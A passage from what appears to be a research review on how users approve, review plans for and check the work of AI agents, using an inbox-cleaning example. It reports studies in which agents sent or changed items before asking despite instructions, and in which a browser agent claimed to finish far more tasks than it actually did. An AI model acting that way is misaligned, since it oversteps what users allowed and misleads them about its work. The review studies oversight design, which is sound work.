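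These findings are based on what people said about their own behaviour. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Survey respondents chose from a fixed list of answers based on the interviews.

### Classifying the actions in the inbox task

A product that asks for approval of only some actions needs a way to decide which ones. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of the consequences of actions in phone apps, developed with 12 experts in four workshops. Its ten general categories cover the user's intent, the effects on the interface, the user and other people, how reversible the action is, and what remains after someone reverses it. They also cover what happens if the agent repeats the action, whether its effect depends on outside circumstances,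 whether the user can verify that it worked, and when its effects appear.

Several of these categories help to separate the actions in the inbox task.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | What remains afterwards? | Effect on the user or other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages | There is no change to reverse | The agent has already seen the contents | May expose private information about the user and their correspondents |
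| Archive newsletters | Yes, though thousands of messages may take several steps | Usually nothing | The user may not notice a missing message for months |
| Move messages to a bin that empties itself | Yes, within a time limit | Nothing, if the user acts in time | The user loses the messages when the limit passes |
| Delete messages permanently | Only with outside help, such as a backup | Any messages missing from the backup stay lost | The user loses records |
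| Email the client | Only if the mail service allows a short delay or recall | The client may already have read it | Informs the client and may change their opinion of the user |

The category for repeated actions matters if the agent loses its connection and retries an action. Archiving a message a second time has no further effect, but sending it again gives the client two copies.

To find out how much say people wanted, the researchers asked 16 annotators to rate recorded phone actions as having minimal, moderate or significant impact. Minimal impact meant the annotator thought an agent could safely carry out the action alone. Moderate impact meant they wanted to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant impact meant they wanted to step in themselves rather than let the agent do it automatically. Archiving a newsletter would probably have minimal impact, and emailing a client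 moderate impact.

An approval prompt would be the wrong control for an action that users would rather do themselves, such as a permanent deletion that could have significant impact. Among the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues, one preferred to delete files himself even when deletion was justified, and another would probably install drivers and change system settings without the agent.

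Reversibility proved hard to judge. Two trained annotators classifying the same action agreed on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. They had five options, so some disagreements may have been about whether undoing an action took one step or several. Even so, the rule "ask before anything irreversible" is less precise than it sounds. Reversibility can also change over time. A customer can easily cancel an order before it ships, but must return it afterwards.

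An undo button also helps only if the user notices the problem. One workshop participant accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and did not notice at first, although the change affected her learning for some time. Wrongly archived messages can also go unnoticed.

### Does the option to approve or undo make people more willing to delegate?

A survey by Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access permissions, suggests that consumers might be more willing to let AI act for them if they keep some control. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* reports that only 37% of North American consumers in the 2026 survey were ready to let AI either make final decisions and act for them or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. For most uses, more than 50% were willing when they could approve or undo an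 action.

A vendor ran this survey on a subject close to its own business, and the article gives no sample size. The two figures may also come from different questions, so the gap between them can't be used to measure how much control increases willingness. The result combines approval and undo, so we can't tell from it which one people value more. This matters to designers because an approval prompt interrupts the user every time, while undo takes effort only when something has gone wrong. However, undo works only for reversible actions.

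### Why wanting approval is different from using it well

To use an approval prompt well, a person has to read it, understand what the action will do, and refuse the action if they don't want it. Wanting to approve an action doesn't show that a person can do this. The Virginia Tech students asked for a preview they had never had, just after an agent had sent an email without one. Nobody tested whether they would have spotted a mistake in the preview, or still read it carefully after 50 emails. About a third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues admitted that they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

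Yan compared what people said in advance with what they later approved. Before the simulated day, participants read eight short descriptions of possible actions and said whether the agent should do each one automatically, ask first or never do it. Thirty-five of them then set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. If they chose "ask" for a category, the agent requested permission before any action of that kind. In 56 cases, the agent asked a participant to approve an action that went beyond the request and matched a description the participant had earlier answered with "never". Participants approved 24 of these actions, and 17 of the 35 approved at least one.

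Some of these changes may have been reasonable. A person might reject optional purchases in general but decide that $12 is a fair price for travel insurance once they see the offer. Other participants may have clicked "allow" without much thought, especially as no real money or data was at risk. Yan's data cannot separate the two explanations. The participants had also already softened their position by choosing "ask" instead of "never" as the rule for the category. Their approvals were consistent with that rule, even when those approvals contradicted the preferences participants had stated a few minutes earlier.

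## Does showing users the plan reveal the mismatch?

A plan review lets users object earlier than an approval prompt does, but it works only if the plan includes the detail that is wrong and the user notices it. Experiments suggest that people often miss faults in a plan that looks sensible, even when a researcher has just asked whether they trust it.

### From request to accepted plan

Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft research prototype that works with websites, code and files. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then drafts a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can accept the plan, edit the steps, describe a change in the chat or ask for a new plan. After each edit, the agent prepares an updated plan for review, and it starts work only when the user accepts one.

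During the task, the agent keeps checking whether it has finished the current step and whether the plan still makes sense. If it needs a new plan, it returns to the planning stage and asks the user to approve the replacement. Otherwise, the user could approve one plan and get the results of another.

The agent also must not change anything while the user is still deciding. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a planning mode they built at Microsoft for an Excel agent. When they gave a single agent instructions for both planning and execution, it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning, so they created a separate planning agent that could read the workbook but had no tools for changing it.

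### The details that expose a mismatch

An agent could describe its plan for the inbox task in vague or specific terms.

| Vague step | Specific step | What the user can correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Go through the mailbox" | "Work in the inbox only, and skip messages you haven't answered" | The folders and messages to leave out |
| "Clean up old messages" | "Archive newsletters older than a month" | The method and the cut-off date |
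| "Notify the client" | "Email Tom Baker at Hartley Foods that Tuesday's meeting is now on Thursday at 10" | The recipient and the content |
| "Finish up" | "Empty the bin, which permanently deletes 212 messages" | An irreversible step that the user never requested |

A vague step in a plan could describe something the user wants or something they would reject. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. If the plan is to find one on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can change the shop. If the step were "find a charger online", the user would not see which shop the agent planned to use.

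It also helps if the plan identifies the agent's guesses. In the Excel prototype, users could ignore the agent's questions, in which case the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan. For the inbox task, an agent might write, "I'm assuming that 'the client' is Tom Baker." Without that line, the agent would appear to have checked the name.

However, more detail makes a plan longer, and people may stop reading it. Kumar and colleagues limited their agent's plans to seven one-sentence steps and told it to leave out low-level technical details. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found its plans wordy or complained that single steps combined several ideas. A short plan can still name the recipients, exclusions and irreversible steps if it leaves out how the agent will search the mailbox.

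### Do people read plans more carefully than permission requests?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more often. The post defends the company's decision to let an automated check replace most approval prompts by default, so evidence that people hardly read the prompts supports its case. It gives no sample size or period for either figure and does not define a rejection.

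A user might reject a plan because it is wrong, or because it is nearly right and needs one change. Kumar and colleagues note that most coding tools with a planning mode do not let users edit the plan directly. Users may therefore send plans back for changes as a normal part of drafting them. If Anthropic counts these as rejections, many of the 39% may be requests for minor changes. Users have much less to adjust when an agent asks to run a single command.

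A plan also gives users more to object to than a single action does. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual actions and rejects any plan containing at least one of them. If the objections are independent, the user will reject a plan of 16 actions about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Real objections are not independent, and a plan rarely lists every command. But the calculation shows that a gap this large could arise even if people read plans no more carefully than prompts.

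The two figures may also come from different people and tasks. Someone who asks for a plan may be more cautious than other users, or be starting a larger and less familiar job. A fairer comparison would follow the same users through similar tasks and record why they rejected each plan or request.

A 39% rejection rate would not show whether people rejected the right plans, because someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would produce the same figure. Anthropic tested approval prompts separately by inserting dangerous commands, but the post reports no such test for plans. To measure whether plan review catches mismatches, researchers need to know in advance which plans are faulty.

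### When a faulty plan looks plausible

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 participants, recruited online, a mixture of correct and faulty plans for six everyday tasks, which an agent carried out in a simulation. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. Its plans were faulty for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan).

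The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group could not change anything, one could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions during execution, and one could do both. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

In the two groups that could not edit plans, 79% to 97% of participants trusted the faulty plans, depending on the task and group, and 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones. Whether a plan was correct therefore made little difference to whether people trusted it. He and colleagues suspect that the plans were convincing because they had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

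Editing the plan helped with the currency task. The request was for two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, and the system could take only one action per step. Participants who couldn't edit the plan had no way to add the missing step, so none of them got a correct result, even if they could correct individual actions. In the two groups that could edit the plan, 10% and 13% did. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but the fault was still hard to spot because the plan included both transactions, and anyone reading it could reasonably expect both to happen.

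Editing also lowered plan quality on all three tasks where the original plan was correct. On the alarm task, 89% and 95% of participants in the groups without plan editing got a correct result, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups with it. Across all six tasks, editing did not significantly change the share of correct results. It did increase mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

Involving users during execution clearly helped with only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. He et al. excluded cases where editing had made the plan worse. In the remaining cases, 4% and 6% of participants got a correct result in the two groups where the agent worked alone, compared with 23% in both groups that could correct its actions. Most participants who could correct the agent still missed the problem or failed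 to fix it.

All four groups saw the plan, so the experiment tested the effect of editing it rather than seeing it. The tasks with faulty plans were also the ones that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, which makes the effects of risk and plan quality hard to separate. Participants were checking requests that someone else had written, and a person planning their own holiday might notice a missing preference that a stranger would not. But participants also knew they had to judge the plan and received a small bonus for good plans and correct results, so they may have read more carefully than someone who wants to get a task done.

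### Can a product encourage people to question a plan?

One approach is to make users think about the plan before they continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another considered how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

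The questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance (accepting AI output without enough scrutiny), and they did not increase mental effort. Combining both exercises brought no clear benefit and may have been counterproductive. Participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, even though it reduced overreliance less. A mail agent could similarly ask, "Which messages does this plan assume you no longer need?"

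It is unclear how well this would work for actions. Participants answered the questions when the draft already existed and they could still reject it, so the experiment does not show whether such questions would stop someone from approving an email they could not take back. People might also start to answer the questions automatically if they appeared before every task.

Kumar and colleagues compared their Excel planning mode with a version of the agent that started work immediately. Twenty-four people used both for open-ended spreadsheet tasks. With the planning mode, they made fewer refinements after the agent started and rated the tool more highly, but their finished workbooks were not notably different. Without a plan, people may have reached a similar result by correcting the spreadsheet afterwards. They could not do the same with a message that a client had already read.

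The planning mode also asked clarifying questions and let people run part of a plan, so the study cannot isolate the effect of showing the plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute the benefits mainly to how people interacted with the agent, including these questions. They were studying a prototype from their own company, Microsoft, which has since released a planning mode in Excel Copilot.

### Changing the plan as the work proceeds

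Users may discover what they want only after seeing some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for this situation. It puts an agent's plan inside a researcher's project document and lets the researcher assign each step to the agent or to themselves. For example, a researcher might choose a few important papers and have the agent search for related ones. They can run one step at a time and remove irrelevant papers from the results before continuing. If they change a step so much that later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces those steps.

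Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat assistant that used the same model and search tools. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat assistant. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. One participant removed a step about autonomous vehicles because it was a distraction, and another repeated a paper search to include their preferred journals or conferences.

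Seven of these researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory, particularly high-level decisions, close reading and writing. These results support the system as a whole but are weaker evidence about plan review, because the chat assistant had no editable plan. The difference between the two systems could come from the plan itself, from running it one step at a time or from being able to edit the results.

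Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people use Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices, all at once. Seven either said they valued planning with the agent because it let them add personal preferences, or added such preferences themselves. These edits, like those in Cocoa, often tailored a plan that was not wrong. This makes it more plausible that many of the rejections in Anthropic's data were requests for revision. One newcomer was "quite lenient on the plans" because they did not yet understand how the system worked.

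Ten participants changed the plan during the task, with mixed success. Three were disappointed when the agent did not follow their changes, and three wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see. Three people complained that the system asked them to approve a change they had just requested.

Mozannar and colleagues also replaced the user with a language model that had extra information about each task. On a set of general research questions, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user could comment on plans, but it could also help when the agent got stuck and supply an answer if the agent had none. The gain shows that outside help was useful, but it doesn't show that people can find faults in a plan.

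### What a plan cannot show

Some choices appear only after the agent starts work. In the aquarium task, Magentic-UI assumed that one participant lived outside Washington state when it looked up prices. A plan to "compare annual passes with daily tickets" would not have revealed that assumption, and it may not have been clear that residence mattered until the agent found the price list. For brainstorming, some Cocoa users preferred to plan one step at a time because each result affected what they wanted to do next.

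Plans with broad steps leave out other choices. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the typical Magentic-UI plan had only two steps. Their example plan for listing recent research papers has one step for finding the papers and another for creating the file. That is probably enough detail for a task that changes nothing else. But a step such as "move the meeting in the calendar" may also notify every guest, and the user could understand the step without realizing this.

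The agent can also depart from a correct plan. In a study by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 cases with a high-quality plan, about a third, still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail of it wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Newer models may fail much less often. Magentic-UI also got a detail wrong when it picked Monday prices for a participant who had asked for a weekend.

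Mozannar and colleagues suggest that agreeing on a plan could let users watch the agent less closely. That could be risky if the agent does not follow the plan, because the user would be paying less attention.

### When should a changed plan need another review?

Asking for approval every time the agent adjusts its plan brings back the constant interruptions that plan review could have reduced, but if the agent never asks, the original approval soon covers little of what it does. A reasonable compromise is to ask only about material changes, such as a new recipient, an added deletion, a higher cost or the removal of an exclusion. The agent would not need approval to search for newsletters in a different order. It also would not need approval for a change the user had just requested, unless it had to guess what the user meant.

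The agent could report minor changes in a summary at the end, which some participants in Cheng and colleagues' sessions would have accepted. But the agent might misjudge which changes are minor, especially if it does not know what the user cares about.

One way to reduce this risk is to include limits in the approval that ordinary software can check. For the inbox task, the user might allow archiving in the inbox and one email to Tom Baker's address, but no deletions. The agent could then change the order or details of its work, but the software would block anything outside those limits until the user approved it. Magentic-UI has a simple version of this control. Users can list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent must ask before visiting any others.

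He and colleagues propose showing, beside each step of the plan, the action the agent expects to take. In their currency task, users could have seen that a step describing two transactions would carry out only one. When a choice depends on later results, Cocoa and the Excel prototype let the user run part of the plan and look at the outcome before continuing.

The user studies above did not test material-change reviews or approvals with limits against simpler alternatives, so it is not clear how many mismatches these controls would prevent. Limits also work better for some details than others. Software can easily check whether an email is going to the approved address, but it can't reliably determine whether the user would have wanted to keep a particular newsletter.

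## When should an agent ask instead of assuming?

In the inbox task, "the client" is ambiguous only if meetings with more than one client moved this week. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not settle which actions the user intended. By this definition, an agent may have to open the calendar before it can tell whether it needs to ask.

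### How an agent can notice several readings

The taxonomy by Cheng and colleagues lists three sources of ambiguity: the user makes a mistake, leaves out a detail, or refers to something that matches several items on the screen. An agent can check for missing details and multiple matches fairly mechanically, by looking for empty required fields and counting the items that match. It could also write out several readings of the request and compare the actions that would follow. If every reading leads to the same actions, it doesn't need to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gives uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 at every step.

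Without such a check, a model can choose one reading and carry on. Language models learn to produce plausible text, and a guessed email address can look as plausible in the recipient field as the right one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents tended to make up missing values rather than ask for them. Common benchmarks may encourage this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that most benchmarks give complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks.

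Telling a model to ask may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

### Horvitz's model of acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the choice between asking and assuming as a comparison of expected utilities. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on this estimate, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing.

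Let p be the probability that the user has the goal the software inferred. Each combination of what the software does and what the user wants has a utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Software does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
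| Software asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The expected utility of acting is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: 1.0p + 0.1(1 − p). For doing nothing, it is 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.6, so software that could not ask should act above 0.6 and do nothing below it. In general, the threshold is

p* = H / (H + B)

where H is the harm of acting when the user does not want it (here 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9) and B is the benefit of acting when the user does (1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6).

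Asking is a third option, usually better than an unwanted action but worse than doing the right thing without a question. With these scores, the expected utility of asking is 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), which is the highest of the three options when p is between about 0.29 and 0.88. The software should therefore ask within that range, do nothing below it and act above it.

The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves.

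### A simpler rule for delegated tasks

Someone who gives an agent a task has already asked for action, so doing nothing is rarely useful. The agent mainly needs to know whether it has understood the request. Let p now be the chance that its assumption is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and q the cost of asking. An agent that acts on the assumption loses nothing with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it loses only q. It should therefore ask when

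(1 − p) × L > q

Suppose the agent is 90% sure its assumption is right, and a question would take the user 10 seconds to answer. If a mistake would take 60 seconds to undo, the expected loss from acting without asking is 0.1 × 60 = 6 seconds, so the agent should act. If it would take an hour, the expected loss is 0.1 × 3,600 = 360 seconds, so the agent should ask. The break-even point is a mistake that takes 100 seconds to undo. To skip the question when a mistake would take an hour to undo, the agent would have to be more than 99.7% sure.

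### Where the rule is hard to apply

The rule needs a well-calibrated p, so an agent that is 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten. If it reports 90% but is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss from the 60-second mistake is 18 seconds, and the agent should have asked. Overconfidence does more damage when the stakes are high. An agent that claims to be 99.9% sure would risk the hour-long mistake because it calculates an expected loss of 3.6 seconds. If it is really right 90% of the time, the expected loss is 360 seconds. Trinh and colleagues found that confident but wrong beliefs were one of the main patterns when agents failed to seek help. A product could instead base p on how often users have corrected similar guesses, though this would not help with unfamiliar tasks.

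Some losses can't be measured in seconds. For example, if the agent tells one client about another client's meeting, the user may lose some of a client's trust. The agent can still use the break-even point without an exact value for L, because it only needs to judge whether the mistake is clearly worse than losing 100 seconds, and this one is. But if L is very large, the rule has the agent ask even when it is almost certain. A fixed requirement, such as approval for every message to someone outside the company, may then work better than a new estimate each time.

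The user may also not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with software tasks, separates whether users can answer a question from whether the information matters. The rule can account for this by multiplying the expected loss by r, the chance that the user can give a useful answer. If a mistake wastes ten minutes and p is 0.9, the expected loss is 60 seconds, enough to justify a 10-second question. If r is only 0.1, the question saves 6 seconds on average, less than the 10 seconds it takes. The assumption is still not safe, so the agent may need to find the options and show them to the user, who might recognize the right one even if they couldn't have described it.

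The rule also treats each choice separately. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Horvitz's model for this, because later steps in a long task depend on earlier ones. L therefore grows as the agent builds on its assumption. One participant in the study received a result so far from what they had intended that they wished the agent had stopped earlier to let them clarify.

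### Morae: pausing at the user's choices

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied blind and low-vision users, who may be unable to see the options an agent passes over. Four people used an existing browser agent for a week. It reported completing 484 feasible tasks but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the other 295, the user had not stated a preference that mattered. The request either lacked details, such as travel dates, or fitted several options, such as equally cheap sparkling waters in different flavours. Interviews suggested that in 95% of these cases, participants had not known there was a choice.

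The agent Morae checks for ambiguity at every step. It generates questions, such as whether several products fit the request, and tries to answer them from the request, the screen and its earlier actions. If it finds an ambiguity that matters, it collects enough detail for the user to make an informed choice, then pauses and shows the options. It completes certain steps before pausing, because stopping too early could leave the user without that detail. For example, a tie for the cheapest water may appear only after the agent has sorted the products by price.

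The researchers tested Morae, three simpler versions and Operator on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary pauses that it made. Pausing earlier than the right step lowered precision but did not count as a missed pause.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed |
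|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause if preferences are unclear | 60.0% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| Ambiguity questions written at the first step | 30.2% | 40.8% | 32.3% | 25.0% |
| New ambiguity questions at every step | 32.6% | 57.9% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| Operator | 58.7% | 59.1% | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Morae | 59.7% | 69.8% | 65.6% | 44.8% |

Morae missed about 30% of the necessary pauses, compared with about 41% for Operator, but roughly 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. It also did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause, so its overall success rate was only about two percentage points higher (55.2% against 53.1%). Half the test tasks were designed to leave a choice open, so whether Morae is an improvement depends on how often users' requests do the same.

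Ten blind and low-vision people then tried both agents. They completed more tasks with Morae than with Operator (5.5 on average, against 3.9) and made more choices that matched their preferences (4.0 against 3.0). The agents also differed in other ways, such as Morae's sounds for each action, so the pauses may not explain the whole gain. Tasks took 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator, and Peng and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to the choices. If a pause takes this user group about 40 seconds, the 10 seconds in the worked example is too low for them. With p still at 0.9, a mistake would have to waste nearly seven minutes for asking to be worthwhile.

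### Do agents ask about the right things?

Some agents cannot ask the user questions. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, two such agents completed none of the ambiguous tasks.

Agents often act on ambiguous requests without asking first. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks, including 45 that were ambiguous. One request was to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails from Alice had that subject. The models were instructed to ask a short question instead of guessing, but in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, they changed or sent something before asking. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. It was 76.1% when the item belonged to a larger structure, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting, and 10.6% when it stood alone. Some of these cases are debatable, since people who reviewed 13 of the ambiguous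 tasks agreed that 10 needed a question.

A stricter policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Developers would have to decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, and the answer is likely to differ between sending email and tidying a folder.

Trinh and colleagues, at Scale AI, measured how often agents failed to ask necessary questions and how often they asked needless ones. They took 300 database and programming tasks and gave each one three to five gaps or contradictions that an agent could not resolve by searching or guessing. Agents could ask a simulated colleague for help. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 39% of the gaps, and 46% of its questions were needless. On the programming tasks, it missed 65%, and 74% of its questions were needless. GPT-5.4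 missed 77% of the gaps in the database tasks. The four models tested completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. The count of needless questions may be too high, because the simulated colleague rejected any question that did not match a gap on its list, even a sensible one.

Newer models still struggle to ask about missing requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with simulated users who put the same tasks in their own words. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting made little difference to the share of requirements it met on these reworded requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

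Forcing the agent to ask a question reduced completion of action tasks in their original wording from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user replied with new constraints. The scoring still used the original instructions, so an agent could lose marks for doing what the user had just asked. Questions would also not have fixed the most common problem, which was that the agent acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. This happened in 59.9% of the cases where a reworded request led to a lower score.

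*LHAW* (2026) found that the most common fault in agents' questions was packing several into one. Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. These results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often real users would find the questions useful.

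### Before the work, at the ambiguous step, or not at all

An agent should usually ask about the goal before it changes anything. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points in a task and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the success rate was 78% when agents got the information a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths and 39% at seven-tenths, compared with 40% without it. Information about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway. In a set of programming tasks, learning about a missing constraint still helped near the end (68% against 56% without it). Some of these groups were very small, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad difference between goals and other details.

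When models decided for themselves when to ask, they asked too late for questions about the goal to be useful. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of 100, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked in its 100 sessions.

However, an agent can't ask about everything at the start because some choices are not yet visible. In the database tasks used by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The version of Morae that wrote its ambiguity questions at the first step also did poorly. A sensible compromise is to let the agent explore without changing anything, then ask. For the inbox task, it could ask at once whether to keep unanswered messages, but check the calendar before asking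 which client the user means. The user may be away from the screen when a later question comes up, so asking it may delay the task.

The agent can also reduce L without requiring an answer by stating its assumption and taking a step that is easy to reverse. It could archive newsletters instead of deleting them and report the cut-off date, or draft the message to Tom Baker without sending it. Horvitz recommended that software respond to uncertainty by "doing less" but doing it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week.

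Participants in Cheng and colleagues' sessions disagreed about whether agents should make assumptions at all, and a visible assumption might satisfy both sides. But the user has to notice it in time, and users in Morae's field study rarely knew that the agent had made a choice for them. Asking is better when the goal itself is unclear, because hundreds of steps take a long time to undo even if each one is reversible. The experiments above did not compare visible assumptions with questions, so it is unknown how often users would catch a wrong assumption.

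## How often should an agent pause for the user to check its work?

An agent can ask a clarifying question only if something shows that the request is unclear. If it selects the wrong date and carries on, nobody finds out until the user checks the work. Checking takes time, but a mistake unnoticed for twenty steps may mean redoing all twenty. Zhou and colleagues, in a paper at the April 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, built a model that places checkpoints to minimize the user's time on the whole task, whereas Horvitz's threshold deals with a single decision.

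### How people check a finished task

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Each person did five tasks with an agent, for 40 trials in total. The tasks were planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task to get to know the agent, then checked the other four tasks only at the end.

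Seven of the eight participants disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. Checking everything was no better, and one said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself". ChatGPT Agent let users take control during a task, but six participants said this kind of control still left them unsure when to look.

In the most common error, an agent carried out a different action from the one it listed. In the travel task, for example, an agent listed a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected, so a user who read only the list would have missed the error.

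Participants mostly dealt with errors in the same order. They started with confirmation, comparing the final screenshot with what they expected. If it looked wrong, they moved to diagnosis, going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to change, and waited while it redid the work from that step. All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 reached a correction.

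There were exceptions. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error, and in two they preferred to download the spreadsheet and fix it themselves. Two people who knew Overcooked well skipped most of the steps and went straight to the important moments.

### The model

Suppose a task has N steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, which can differ from step to step. Suppose also that after one wrong step, everything that follows is wrong until someone corrects it. If p is 0.9 at every step, the chance of getting three steps in a row right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

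The model uses four times, all in seconds.

| Time | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Confirmation (c) | The user judges whether the work up to the checkpoint is correct |
| Diagnosis (d) | The user inspects one step while looking for the first mistake |
| Correction (k) | The user tells the agent what went wrong |
| Redo (r) | The agent carries out one step again |

The first run of each step is left out, since it takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are.

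Say the user has verified the first i steps, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time still to come is

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ Fₘ × [Dₘ + k + Rₘ + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j.

The user spends time c at the checkpoint whatever they find. P is the probability that all the steps since the last checkpoint are right, calculated by multiplying their success probabilities. If they are all right, the task continues from step j, and V(j) is the expected remaining time if the later checkpoints are in the best places.

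The sum covers the cases where something is wrong. Fₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. In that case, the user inspects every step from i + 1 to m, which takes Dₘ, and spends k explaining the correction. The agent then redoes steps m to j, which takes Rₘ. The user now knows that the steps before m are correct, so the calculation continues from step m − 1, with V(m − 1) remaining.

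The algorithm finds the best checkpoints by working backwards from the end of the task. The user always checks the work at the end, after which no time remains, so V(N) = 0. When only the last step is unverified, the final check is the only option, and the remaining time is easy to calculate. With two steps unverified, the algorithm uses that value to compare checking after the first step with waiting until the end. It continues to the start of the task, recording the best next checkpoint for each position. If the user later finds an error and returns to an earlier position, the system looks up the best checkpoint from there. If the agent has changed its remaining steps, the system repeats the calculation for those steps.

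Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time, k, when they run the algorithm. Every error must be corrected eventually, so k does not affect where the checkpoints should go.

### A task with two steps

Let confirmation, diagnosis and redoing a step each cost 1, and let each step succeed with probability 0.9.

Start with the position where the user has already verified step 1. They confirm the result of step 2, at a cost of 1. One time in ten it is wrong, so they spend 1 on diagnosis, the agent spends 1 redoing it, and they are back where they were:

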